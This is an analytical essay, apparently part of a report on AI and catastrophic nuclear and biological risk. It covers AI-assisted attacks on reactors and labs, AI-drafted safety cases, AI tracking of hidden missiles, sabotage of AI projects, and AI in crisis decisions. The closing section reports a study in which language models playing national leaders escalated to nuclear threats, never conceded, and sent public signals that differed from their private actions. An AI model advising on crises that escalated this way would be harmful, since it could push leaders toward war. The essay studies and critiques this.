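Nuclear operators **air-gap** critical digital controls, keeping them physically disconnected from other networks. A reactor also has separate safety systems that shut it down and keep it cool, so taking over one controller would not normally release radiation. None of the public cases involves both protections.

| Case | What the attacker could already reach | What an isolated reactor system would add |
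|---|---|---|
| AISI's "Cooling Tower" | The simulated network | A way in, active defenders and separate safety systems |
| Controller test reported by Jones | Industrial controllers in a test | The plant around the controllers, including its guards and safety systems |
| Monterrey water utility | An office network linked to the control systems | No direct link to cross |
| US controller campaign | Controllers accessible from the internet | No internet access, and much stricter supervision |

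Keeping a facility's controls off the internet does not fully protect them. Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's controls were not connected. By most accounts, it got in on a portable device. Isolated systems still need maintenance, new parts and software updates, and each of these gives a supplier or an insider some access.

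AI could help an attacker deceive such a person or pose as a trusted supplier. Lackner and Kara therefore recommend stronger training against insider threats, AI tools that detect phishing emails, and supply chain security that accounts for what AI can do. But the team behind Stuxnet was very capable and knew the plant in detail. In the AI-assisted cases, attackers worked faster against much easier targets, so these cases are weak evidence that a less skilled group could carry out a similar attack on a reactor.

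Defenders can use AI too, but perhaps not on equal terms. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the cost of running the most powerful models may favour attackers. If a thorough search for flaws costs $1,000 per system, a company with 1,000 systems has to spend $1 million to search them all, while an attacker can search just one for $1,000. Speed may also be a problem for defenders. In a survey reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), national security practitioners named response time as the biggest gap in defences against AI threats.

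The cost problem may not apply to a reactor's critical controls, because they have few outside connections and the operator has less to search. A water company with hundreds of pumping stations has much more to search.

### Biological facilities

Biological laboratories have no equivalent of the Category I thresholds, because even a tiny stolen sample can be enough. Staff might never notice it was missing, so security depends heavily on the people with access.

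The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters already had the skills and access he needed, so AI would have added little. It could be more useful to an outsider who wanted to impersonate a colleague or persuade an employee to help.

In principle, an attacker could also sabotage a laboratory to release a pathogen. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. High-containment laboratories now use several barriers, including sealed cabinets, filtered air and protective clothing. But computers increasingly run the ventilation, freezers and doors, so a single computer intrusion could affect more than one barrier. If the pathogen is contagious, one infected worker might be enough to start an outbreak.

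Automated cloud laboratories could help someone do weapons work, but they could also be attacked. An intruder might steal confidential research or alter results without stopping the machines. Fast16 similarly altered the results of engineering simulations, and its victims saw no sign that anything was wrong. A laboratory that repeats important experiments on separate equipment would be more likely to notice altered results.

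Attackers might also target pathogen data. Many genetic sequences are already public, so the concern is partly that attackers could alter the data rather than steal it. A false entry in a sequence database could mislead people developing a vaccine or tracing an outbreak. The main public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange data every day, which protects against the loss of one copy but can also spread an error to all three.

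Many companies could screen DNA orders against the same list of dangerous sequences. If someone tampered with that list, several companies might miss the same dangerous order. Comparing the live list with offline copies can reduce this risk.

These biological risks are mostly inferences from how laboratories work and from attacks in other industries. They deserve particular attention in laboratories adding remote access, because systems are easier to separate before staff depend on the connections between them.

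### AI in reactor licensing

AI could also make a nuclear plant less safe even without an attacker. Several companies want to use language models to prepare the documents regulators need before approving a reactor. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that this could introduce errors into the safety analysis and weaken engineers' understanding of the plant.

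A company that wants to operate a reactor has to show that it understands the hazards and can control them. In the United Kingdom, it does this in a **safety case**, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe. Regulators examine the design before construction and supervise the plant until it closes.

The industry argues for using AI because this process takes too long. Microsoft calls licensing the biggest bottleneck for new nuclear projects in a document quoted by Guerra and Khlaaf. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, says AI can analyze past licensing data and help engineers draft new documents faster. Engineers would then review and refine them. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, has trained its own model on its nuclear data.

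Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that review will catch enough mistakes. A language model can write a convincing passage that misstates a safety standard or leaves out a hazard, and automation bias may lead reviewers to trust it. Suppose engineers make 30 errors in a document and their colleagues catch 90 per cent, leaving three. An AI draft with 20 errors would be worse if the errors were so convincing that reviewers caught only 80 per cent, leaving four.

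Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 NASA review of proposals to use language models for safety arguments. The NASA researchers found no studies that properly compared the costs of different methods or measured how automation affects the people who check the results. The lack of such studies is a good reason to demand evidence before relying on the models, but it does not prove that AI drafts are less safe.

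Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's other evidence is less persuasive. They cite a test in which GPT-4o correctly answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions, but newer models are much more capable. They also cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. That study tested tools from early 2025, and programming is a different task from checking a safety case.

Their strongest argument would apply even if models made no mistakes. Writing a safety case forces engineers to think through what could go wrong and how the plant would respond. If a model writes it instead, the company could end up with an accurate document that nobody on its staff fully understands. That would matter if operators faced an emergency the document does not cover.

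This objection applies much more to some tasks than others. An engineer loses little understanding by using AI to find an old document or format a table, but may lose a lot by asking it to identify the plant's hazards. The companies promise human review without distinguishing between these uses, so regulators would need to ask which parts a model wrote and who can explain them.

Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about security. A model that helps with licensing may need access to sensitive plant designs, which would put much of the information an attacker needs in one place. Attackers could try to extract the designs or tamper with the model's training data.

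Regulators could test the claims on both sides by adding known errors to human and AI drafts and asking qualified engineers to find them. The test should measure how long the review takes, how many errors remain, and whether the engineers can afterwards explain the plant's safety systems without the document. If regulators begin using AI to review applications, they should avoid relying on the model that wrote them, since it could miss the same hazard in both the writing and the review.

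## Could AI undermine the ability to retaliate?

An attacker could take away a rival's second-strike capability by destroying its nuclear weapons before they are used, disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or shooting down the missiles that survive. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace consider all three methods in their Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, which they discussed with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence but could set off an arms race.

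### How AI could help find hidden weapons

An opponent usually knows where missile silos are, so states protect them with thick concrete and steel. Missiles on trucks and submarines are safe only while they stay hidden. Russia and China put many of their missiles on trucks, and the United Kingdom relies entirely on submarines.

An intelligence agency can use satellite images, intercepted radio signals and data from aircraft to find a missile truck. AI can combine clues from these sources that mean little separately. For example, a blurred shape under trees could be a timber lorry, but it deserves a closer look if a missile unit's radio was active in the same valley an hour earlier. Austin Long of MIT notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that a US intelligence agency already uses machine learning to process satellite images, and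 that these images are the basis for much US military targeting.

A sighting quickly goes out of date. A truck travelling at 60 km/h could be up to 10 km away after ten minutes, which gives a search area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour the area is nine times as large, although roads and terrain limit where the truck can go. Tracking therefore depends heavily on the revisit time, which is the time between satellite passes. AI can predict where the truck went, but it can't detect movements that no sensor recorded.

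Submarines are harder to find because radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. AI might pick out a submarine's faint sound in recordings from thousands of underwater sensors. It could combine that sound with readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar, which might show a slight wake on the surface. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could give warning when a submarine passes through.

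### The argument before the current AI boom

The worry that hidden nuclear weapons could be found is older than today's AI models. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology was making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. The United States also now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors than in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

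Lieber and Press listed AI as only one of the technologies that made the problem worse. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal, partly because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think US missile submarines were vulnerable. This gap is important but leaves much of the argument intact, because Lieber and Press expected that the most powerful countries could keep their forces safe and that weaker countries with small arsenals would struggle.

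Evidence from the Cold War partly supports both sides. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s, because Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But he says the advantage was never enough for a complete disarming strike. Both accounts can be true, since the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land.

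RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three 2017 workshops, each with 15 to 19 participants, about what might happen by 2040. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists thought AI could track an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought states would be able to fool the tracking system. The workshops were too small to show how likely either outcome is, but the same disagreement continues today.

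Geist and Lohn also describe a RAND model of what happens after an attacker finds a missile truck. The truck can keep moving while the weapon is on its way. Even with a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three to five submarine-launched nuclear warheads to be confident of destroying one truck, or 300 to 500 for a hundred trucks. Weapons fired from much closer would be more effective, but the defender would probably notice them arriving near its borders.

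### How many weapons survive?

An attacker could destroy almost all of an arsenal and still suffer terrible retaliation. The following calculation is an original illustration with invented figures. If an attacker destroys each of $N$ launchers independently with probability $p$, the expected number of survivors is $N(1-p)$ and the chance that none survives is $p^N$.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
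|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

A state with four launchers is in much more danger than one with a hundred, even when the attacker is less effective against each launcher. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 97.4 per cent chance of destroying each one if there are four, but a 99.9 per cent chance if there are a hundred.

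A second type of weapon helps a small state considerably. If the state with four launchers also had two submarines at sea, and the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of sinking each, the chance that nothing survived would fall from 66 to 16 per cent. Counting the submarines also understates their importance, because each can carry many warheads.

The formula assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', but the attacker might use the same sensor network to look for all the launchers, and the defender might use the same kind of decoy to hide them all. Suppose that nine times out of ten the network works well and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the hundred launchers. The other time, the decoys work and the chance falls to 59 per cent.

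Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed overall, and the expected number of survivors is still five. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 33 per cent, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the decoys work and about 41 survive. Shared failures therefore make the attacker more likely either to succeed completely or to fail disastrously. A defender can protect itself by hiding its weapons in several different ways, so that one breakthrough does not expose them all.

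Missile defence adds to the danger for countries with small arsenals. Lalwani thinks US defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would do far worse against a large number. A country with only one or two surviving missiles might therefore be unable to retaliate, while a country with fifty almost certainly could.

### How certain does an attacker need to be?

Specialists disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. US policy has long been based on a different view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI that finds more weapons is useful even if it never finds them all.

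Optimists go further than most academics. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes their argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small probability of retaliation is enough. The attacker with a 66 per cent chance of destroying all four launchers would still face about a one-in-three chance of a nuclear strike in return. Most leaders would surely find that risk unacceptable in peacetime, but in a crisis, a leader who already expected a nuclear attack might accept it.

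This disagreement depends on what leaders would risk, so sensor tests can't settle it. The best evidence is the record of past crises. If the chance that a few weapons would survive deterred leaders with a large nuclear advantage, the optimists would have a stronger case. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but Winter-Levy notes that its leaders also worried about public opinion and about starting another war.

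### Why finding everything is so hard

The oceans are enormous and getting noisier as commercial shipping grows, while submarines are getting quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided with each other. Even a partial network of underwater drones would need a huge number of vehicles, most of which can't stay at sea for long or communicate secretly over long distances. An opponent could also sabotage the sensors, or trigger false detections by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker.

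A country can move its missile trucks at night or under cloud, and hide them in tunnels or beneath netting. It can also build decoys and jam signals, and in a war it could attack its opponent's satellites. Many of these measures are cheap, so a country doesn't need AI as good as its opponent's to protect its weapons.

AI might also help the side that is hiding. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". For example, a defender could use AI to work out which decoys are most likely to fool an attacker's image classifier. The attacker could train the classifier on those decoys, but would never know whether there were others.

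The attacker also has to find the submarines, trucks and silos at roughly the same time, and it can't rehearse the full attack against the real targets. A navy may track one submarine for a week without learning whether it could track every submarine on the day of a war. Cyberattacks on nuclear command networks have the same problem. Winter-Levy considers them the most uncertain part of the debate, because an attacker can test malware only on a model of the network, which may be wrong.

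Even a successful attack on those networks might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter that may order them to retaliate if they conclude that the United Kingdom has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system meant to ensure that its forces could still launch after its leaders were dead.

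These objections are convincing for gradual progress, but less so if AI improves faster than militaries can respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that one country could gain a very large lead in AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that rapid progress could create temporary "windows of vulnerability". A country that covered the seabed with sensors would attract attention, but if it instead used better software to analyze data it already collected, its rivals might not know they needed new decoys.

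Militaries could test much of this on their own forces, with one team hiding trucks and submarines and deploying decoys while another uses AI to find the real targets. The most useful measure would be how often the second team had an accurate position for every real target at the same moment, which is much harder than finding 95 per cent of them over a month. The exercise should also record whether the misses happened together, because shared failures greatly change the odds of locating every target at once. Governments would almost certainly keep the results secret, so the public may never see the best evidence.

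### What governments may do if they believe it

Geist and Lohn point out that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A government that overestimates a rival's system may build more weapons than it needs. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and thinks its rival could destroy 90 per cent of them, leaving five. If it comes to believe that AI has raised the figure to 95 per cent, it will think it needs 100 launchers for five to survive. If AI made no difference, ten would survive, and the rival would face an arsenal twice as large as before.

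A frightened government could also disperse its launchers or keep them moving, which makes accidents more likely. It could let lower-ranking commanders order a launch if an attack cut them off from their leaders. Or it could adopt **launch on warning**, which means firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. This protects missiles an attacker could otherwise destroy on the ground, but it makes an early-warning error far more dangerous.

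Russia may be an example. Geist and Lohn say that Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It then seems to have changed its plans because it worried that the mobile missiles might not survive a US attack, and it developed a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat. A silo is unlikely to survive a direct attack, so Russia would be under pressure to launch the Sarmat early. Russia was worried about US weapons and sensors in general, which AI was one possible way to improve in the future.

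China's expansion is harder to interpret. Lieber and Press wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (May 2023) that China was on course to double its deployed arsenal from about 350 to 700 warheads within a few years. Fear of better US surveillance would be a good reason to expand, but so would US missile defences or a wish for more influence, so the growth is not evidence that AI caused it.

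Horowitz argues that the more a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its own nuclear forces. This suggests that small nuclear powers may react most strongly to AI surveillance. But Horowitz thinks some of the fears are exaggerated, since military leaders usually want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. He acknowledges there is not yet enough evidence to test either view.

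The timing and details of what states do would be better evidence. If a country added decoys and changed its patrols soon after a rival introduced AI surveillance, and its officials gave that as the reason in internal documents, there would be a strong case that the surveillance prompted the changes. The case would be weaker if the country had planned the changes years earlier, or if it built up forces that AI surveillance did not threaten.

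### Fear that a rival's AI lead will be decisive

A government could also fear a rival's AI even if its own missiles were safe for the moment. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang consider what would happen if one country were about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the three expect rival powers to fear for their survival and stop the project by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or physical attacks on the computers and power supplies it needs.

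Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this **mutual assured AI malfunction**, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. In theory, each country would expect the others to sabotage its project if it raced for superintelligence, so none would race and no sabotage would be needed.

The threat is credible only if a government thinks losing the race would be worse than the risks of an attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government considers domination by a rival as bad as a major war. It thinks sabotage has a one-in-five chance of starting such a war and, if there is no war, a one-in-two chance of stopping the project. It should attack only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival's lead will be decisive. If sabotage were less likely to stop the project, that threshold would be higher.

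Winter-Levy and Lalwani give several reasons to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they can't make it give up things it cares about. The United States also lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology. If nuclear retaliation remains possible, a country that falls behind in AI can still protect its most important interests, so it has less reason to attack a rival's data centres.

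The fear of a decisive lead therefore depends partly on whether AI can find hidden weapons. Goldstein and Salib warn in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that if very advanced AI threatened deterrence, states would take high-risk steps to keep their ability to retaliate. One such step could be an attack on another country's AI project, which that country might see as the start of a war.

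Governments would also have to know when to act. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that US intelligence estimates varied widely on when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Even after US aircraft detected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed about what had caused them. A breakthrough in AI might leave no physical trace. Governments could therefore act too late because they waited for proof, or attack a harmless project because they relied on rumours.

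Sabotage might also only delay a project. Iran, for example, kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet. An AI developer could move its work to other data centres, or keep copies of its models in places an attacker doesn't know about. Repeated attacks might slow the developer further, but each would again risk retaliation.

To judge whether MAIM could work, researchers would need to know how accurately governments can follow each other's AI projects and how long an attack would delay a project. Exercises with experienced officials could show whether they would treat an attack on a data centre as a crime, a limited military strike or the start of a war. Public threats would be weaker evidence, because a government that wants to deter its rivals has good reason to sound more willing to attack than it is.

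## Does AI make leaders misjudge a crisis?

A government whose nuclear forces are safe can still start a war by misreading what its opponent is doing. AI could contribute to such a mistake at any stage from collecting sensor data to briefing the leader, even if only humans have the authority to launch a weapon. The experiments so far are better evidence of how AI models and ordinary people respond to invented crises than of how leaders would respond to a real one.

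### From the sensor to the leader

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saw five missiles on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). Technicians told him they couldn't find the missiles on radar or through telescopes, and he couldn't see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. He correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm.

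Petrov worked near the start of a long process. After a warning arrives, analysts combine it with other intelligence, planners prepare possible responses, and leaders talk to their advisers and perhaps to the opponent. AI could be used at each stage.

| Stage | What AI could do | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether a sensor reading is a missile | It misclassifies something unlike its training data |
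| Intelligence fusion | Combine images, intercepted messages and reports into one assessment | It counts the same evidence twice or hides a disagreement between sources |
| Option generation | Propose responses and predict their results | It leaves out a sensible option or presents a guess about the opponent as a forecast |
| Communication | Translate, summarise and draft messages | It loses a hint of compromise or makes a warning sound like a threat |

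The type of software matters at the warning stage. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) distinguishes rules-based systems, which follow fixed logic, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data in ways that people find hard to understand. A rules-based system could include Petrov's reasoning that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, but only if a programmer had thought of it beforehand. The designers of the 1983 system had not allowed for sunlight reflecting off clouds, which caused the alarm. A neural network might learn something similar to Petrov's reasoning from simulated attacks, but its operators would struggle to find out whether it had.

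Combining reports can create false confidence even if each one is accurate. In a hypothetical case, a leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000. A satellite alert that is 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise raises this to about 1 per cent. If an AI system then writes a second report based on the same alert, and the leader treats it as separate evidence of the same strength, the estimate jumps to 50 per cent even though the report contains no new information. Human analysts make this mistake too, but software can turn one sensor reading into a dozen confidently worded summaries within seconds.

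Accurate intelligence can also leave an opponent's intentions unclear. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes a Cold War exercise in which Soviet intelligence saw the American preparations but could not tell that the warheads were fake, so Soviet leaders readied real ones. American intelligence noticed, but Leonard Perroots, an air force general, advised against responding in kind. Brookings suggests that AI might have chosen war in this crisis and two others.

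That is speculation, and the answer depends heavily on what the system does. Software that only reported the movement of Soviet warheads would have given Perroots facts he already had. A system that recommended matching each Soviet step could have done real damage, because Perroots's contribution was to recognise that the Soviet Union was reacting to the exercise.

### How a human can decide without much control

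Suppose a planning system produces twenty possible responses to an attack on a warship. It ranks them by predicted losses and shows the president the top three, all of which are military strikes. The president considers them carefully and picks the mildest. A human has made the decision, as the rules require, but the president never saw the option of waiting a day for better information.

Human staff have always filtered options for leaders, but a president can ask an adviser why an option is missing, and advisers from different departments often disagree. If every department used the same AI model, their advice might look like a consensus even though it all came from one source.

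A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not necessarily protect Petrov's role. His job was to judge a warning and pass it on, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could replace him with an AI classifier and still say truthfully that only its leader can order a nuclear strike.

Edward Geist of RAND told the World Economic Forum that new AI capabilities could make people think they would lose if they hesitated, which could give them "itchier trigger fingers" while humans were still nominally in control. To have meaningful control, a leader needs enough time to question the advice and at least one source of information that has not passed through the same software, as Petrov had from the technicians.

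### What the nuclear powers have disclosed

Outsiders know little about how much AI is already in these systems. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a February 2026 survey of official material by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that China and India have released little about their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), while the United States has published a great deal. All three have issued many documents on AI, including its military uses. China and the United States have jointly called for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

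Such a survey partly reflects how much each country discloses, so finding more American projects than Chinese ones does not show that China uses less AI. This difference in openness could itself cause trouble in a crisis, because US officials would have to guess how Chinese warning systems reach their conclusions and might assume the worst.

SIPRI (2025) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states were investing in military AI, partly to make better and faster decisions. Just over half had explicitly said they intended to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements don't specify whether AI ranks the warnings leaders receive or writes the options they choose from.

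### Will leaders hand over the launch decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay by the defence analyst Peter W. Singer, argues that governments will not let AI decide whether to launch. An opponent could trick such a system by manipulating the data it receives, and the system could not be trained on past nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states because there have been none. US legislation calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

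Singer doubts that leaders will hand nuclear decisions to AI, mainly for political reasons. Leaders who wouldn't let AI choose a Supreme Court judge are unlikely to let it make the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to give up power. He also thinks militaries have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. AI helps them find and hit moving targets in a long conventional war, but nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

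This argument is convincing for a machine that launches entirely on its own. The closest known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that once operators activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. Even leaders who feared sudden death kept a human at the end of the process, but that official would have relied on a machine to determine that the country was under attack and its leaders were dead.

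Singer's argument is weaker when applied to AI that advises leaders. He doubts that leaders would blindly follow an AI system against their own judgement, but the president who picks from three filtered options is using his own judgement. The early-warning AI that Bajema and Zarka described strongly affects what the leader decides, even if, as Singer can say, it does not make the launch decision. Separately, the Chinese requests for proposals are public documents, so they would not show secret projects.

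### Why a leader might want an automated threat

Some leaders might give up control over a nuclear launch because doing so would frighten an adversary. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe, since a country that carries one out against another nuclear power risks its own destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could put the same pressure on an adversary to back down.

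Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch the nuclear attack automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed his orders.

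In the two experiments on the public, each person read one version, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) in the third experiment read both in random order. The second experiment used milder wording that no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision.

| Effect of the automated threat | 800 members of the UK public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the UK public, 2024 | 117 UK MPs, 2024 |
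|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Russia to carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points more likely | More likely | No difference, about 39% for both |
| Supported crossing Putin's red line | Less | No statistically significant difference | About 9 percentage points less |
| Expected an accidental launch | Over 13 percentage points more likely | More likely | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

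The MPs were less willing to cross the line even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates, or that an automated threat would make it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Because the MPs read both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

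In a real crisis, NATO might not know whether the system was on. If NATO governments thought Putin was bluffing and sent their aircraft, he might be unable to stop the launch. The experiments removed this uncertainty by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the orders. They also measured how the threatened country reacts, so they don't show that any leader would risk building such a system. But they give one reason to doubt Singer's claim that leaders would never consider it.

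### Racing, miscalculation and speed

In the second half of his essay, Singer argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. He gives three mechanisms, and the evidence for them differs.

The first is arms racing. In the past, a country could lag well behind and still feel fairly secure. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, though the United States has 3,700. Singer thinks leaders see AI differently because they fear that even a small lead by a rival could become permanent. As evidence, he quotes the Trump administration's claim that AI "will decide the future" and China's promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in it.

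These statements are good evidence that governments worry about falling behind, or at least want support for spending money, but not that the worry has brought anyone closer to war. Singer's better example is the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He says this belief contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The second mechanism is miscalculation. Intelligence agencies can count ships and missiles, but they can't easily tell how well a rival's AI would perform in battle. Before the First World War, many leaders wrongly believed that new technology such as fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

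The AI Frontiers essay also uses the 2026 war between the United States and Iran to show what militaries want from AI. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and drones hunted hidden Iranian missiles. AI had no known role in any nuclear decision. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war provides little reassurance about a conflict in which the same systems track a nuclear-armed state's missiles.

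The third mechanism is speed, and its connection to AI is the weakest. Singer focuses on hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre in flight. He says they could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, because defenders detect them later, but he notes that they don't fly much faster than long-range ballistic missiles. Infrared satellites can detect the launch of either, so a country with good satellites mainly loses time for confirming the warning by radar and working out where the weapon is going.

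This loss still matters, since Petrov relied on a second type of sensor. But since the Cold War, missiles launched from nearby submarines have been able to arrive within about ten minutes. Singer recommends making hypersonic weapons a priority for arms control, which could be worthwhile but would not address AI that filters warnings or options.

### The King's College simulation and the 95 per cent figure

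Singer's essay opens with a widely reported claim that AI models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulated crises. The figure has a narrower meaning in its source, the King's College London study *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a score that the models could not see.

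Payne reports that in 95 per cent of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. He gives the same figure for games with "tactical nuclear use", which he defines as any move with a score of 450 or more. This definition covers a limited nuclear strike, which scores 450, but also two threats to attack cities, which score 850 and 950.

| What happened | Share of the 21 games |
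|---|---|
| Both sides signalled possible nuclear use, or went further | 95% |
| At least one side made a move scoring 450 or more, including some threats | 95% |
| At least one side made a move scoring 850 or more | 76% |
| A side reached all-out nuclear war | 14% (3 games) |
| A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war | 5% (1 game) |

The second figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. Payne says that three times, threats against cities came without an earlier nuclear strike, so a few of the 20 games might have involved no strike at all. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

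The 95 per cent is also a share of games, each of which could include dozens of decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model made moves at this level no more than 11 per cent of the time.

The critique focuses mainly on a rule that simulated accidents. When a model made a nuclear-level move, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with a move one to three steps more severe. There were 46 such accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. Simulating accidental escalation is realistic, but counting the results as the model's behaviour makes the model look more aggressive than it was.

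The scoring rewarded aggression too. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. A player who wants to win such a game has little reason to concede, though Payne finds the result alarming.

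The games can't show what a government would do, because no humans played and nobody had anything to lose. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that language models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne's results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. GPT-5.2 made a move scoring 450 or more in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline scenarios also had different stories, some of them more frightening, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Still, an official could get very different advice about the same military balance depending on how they described the crisis.

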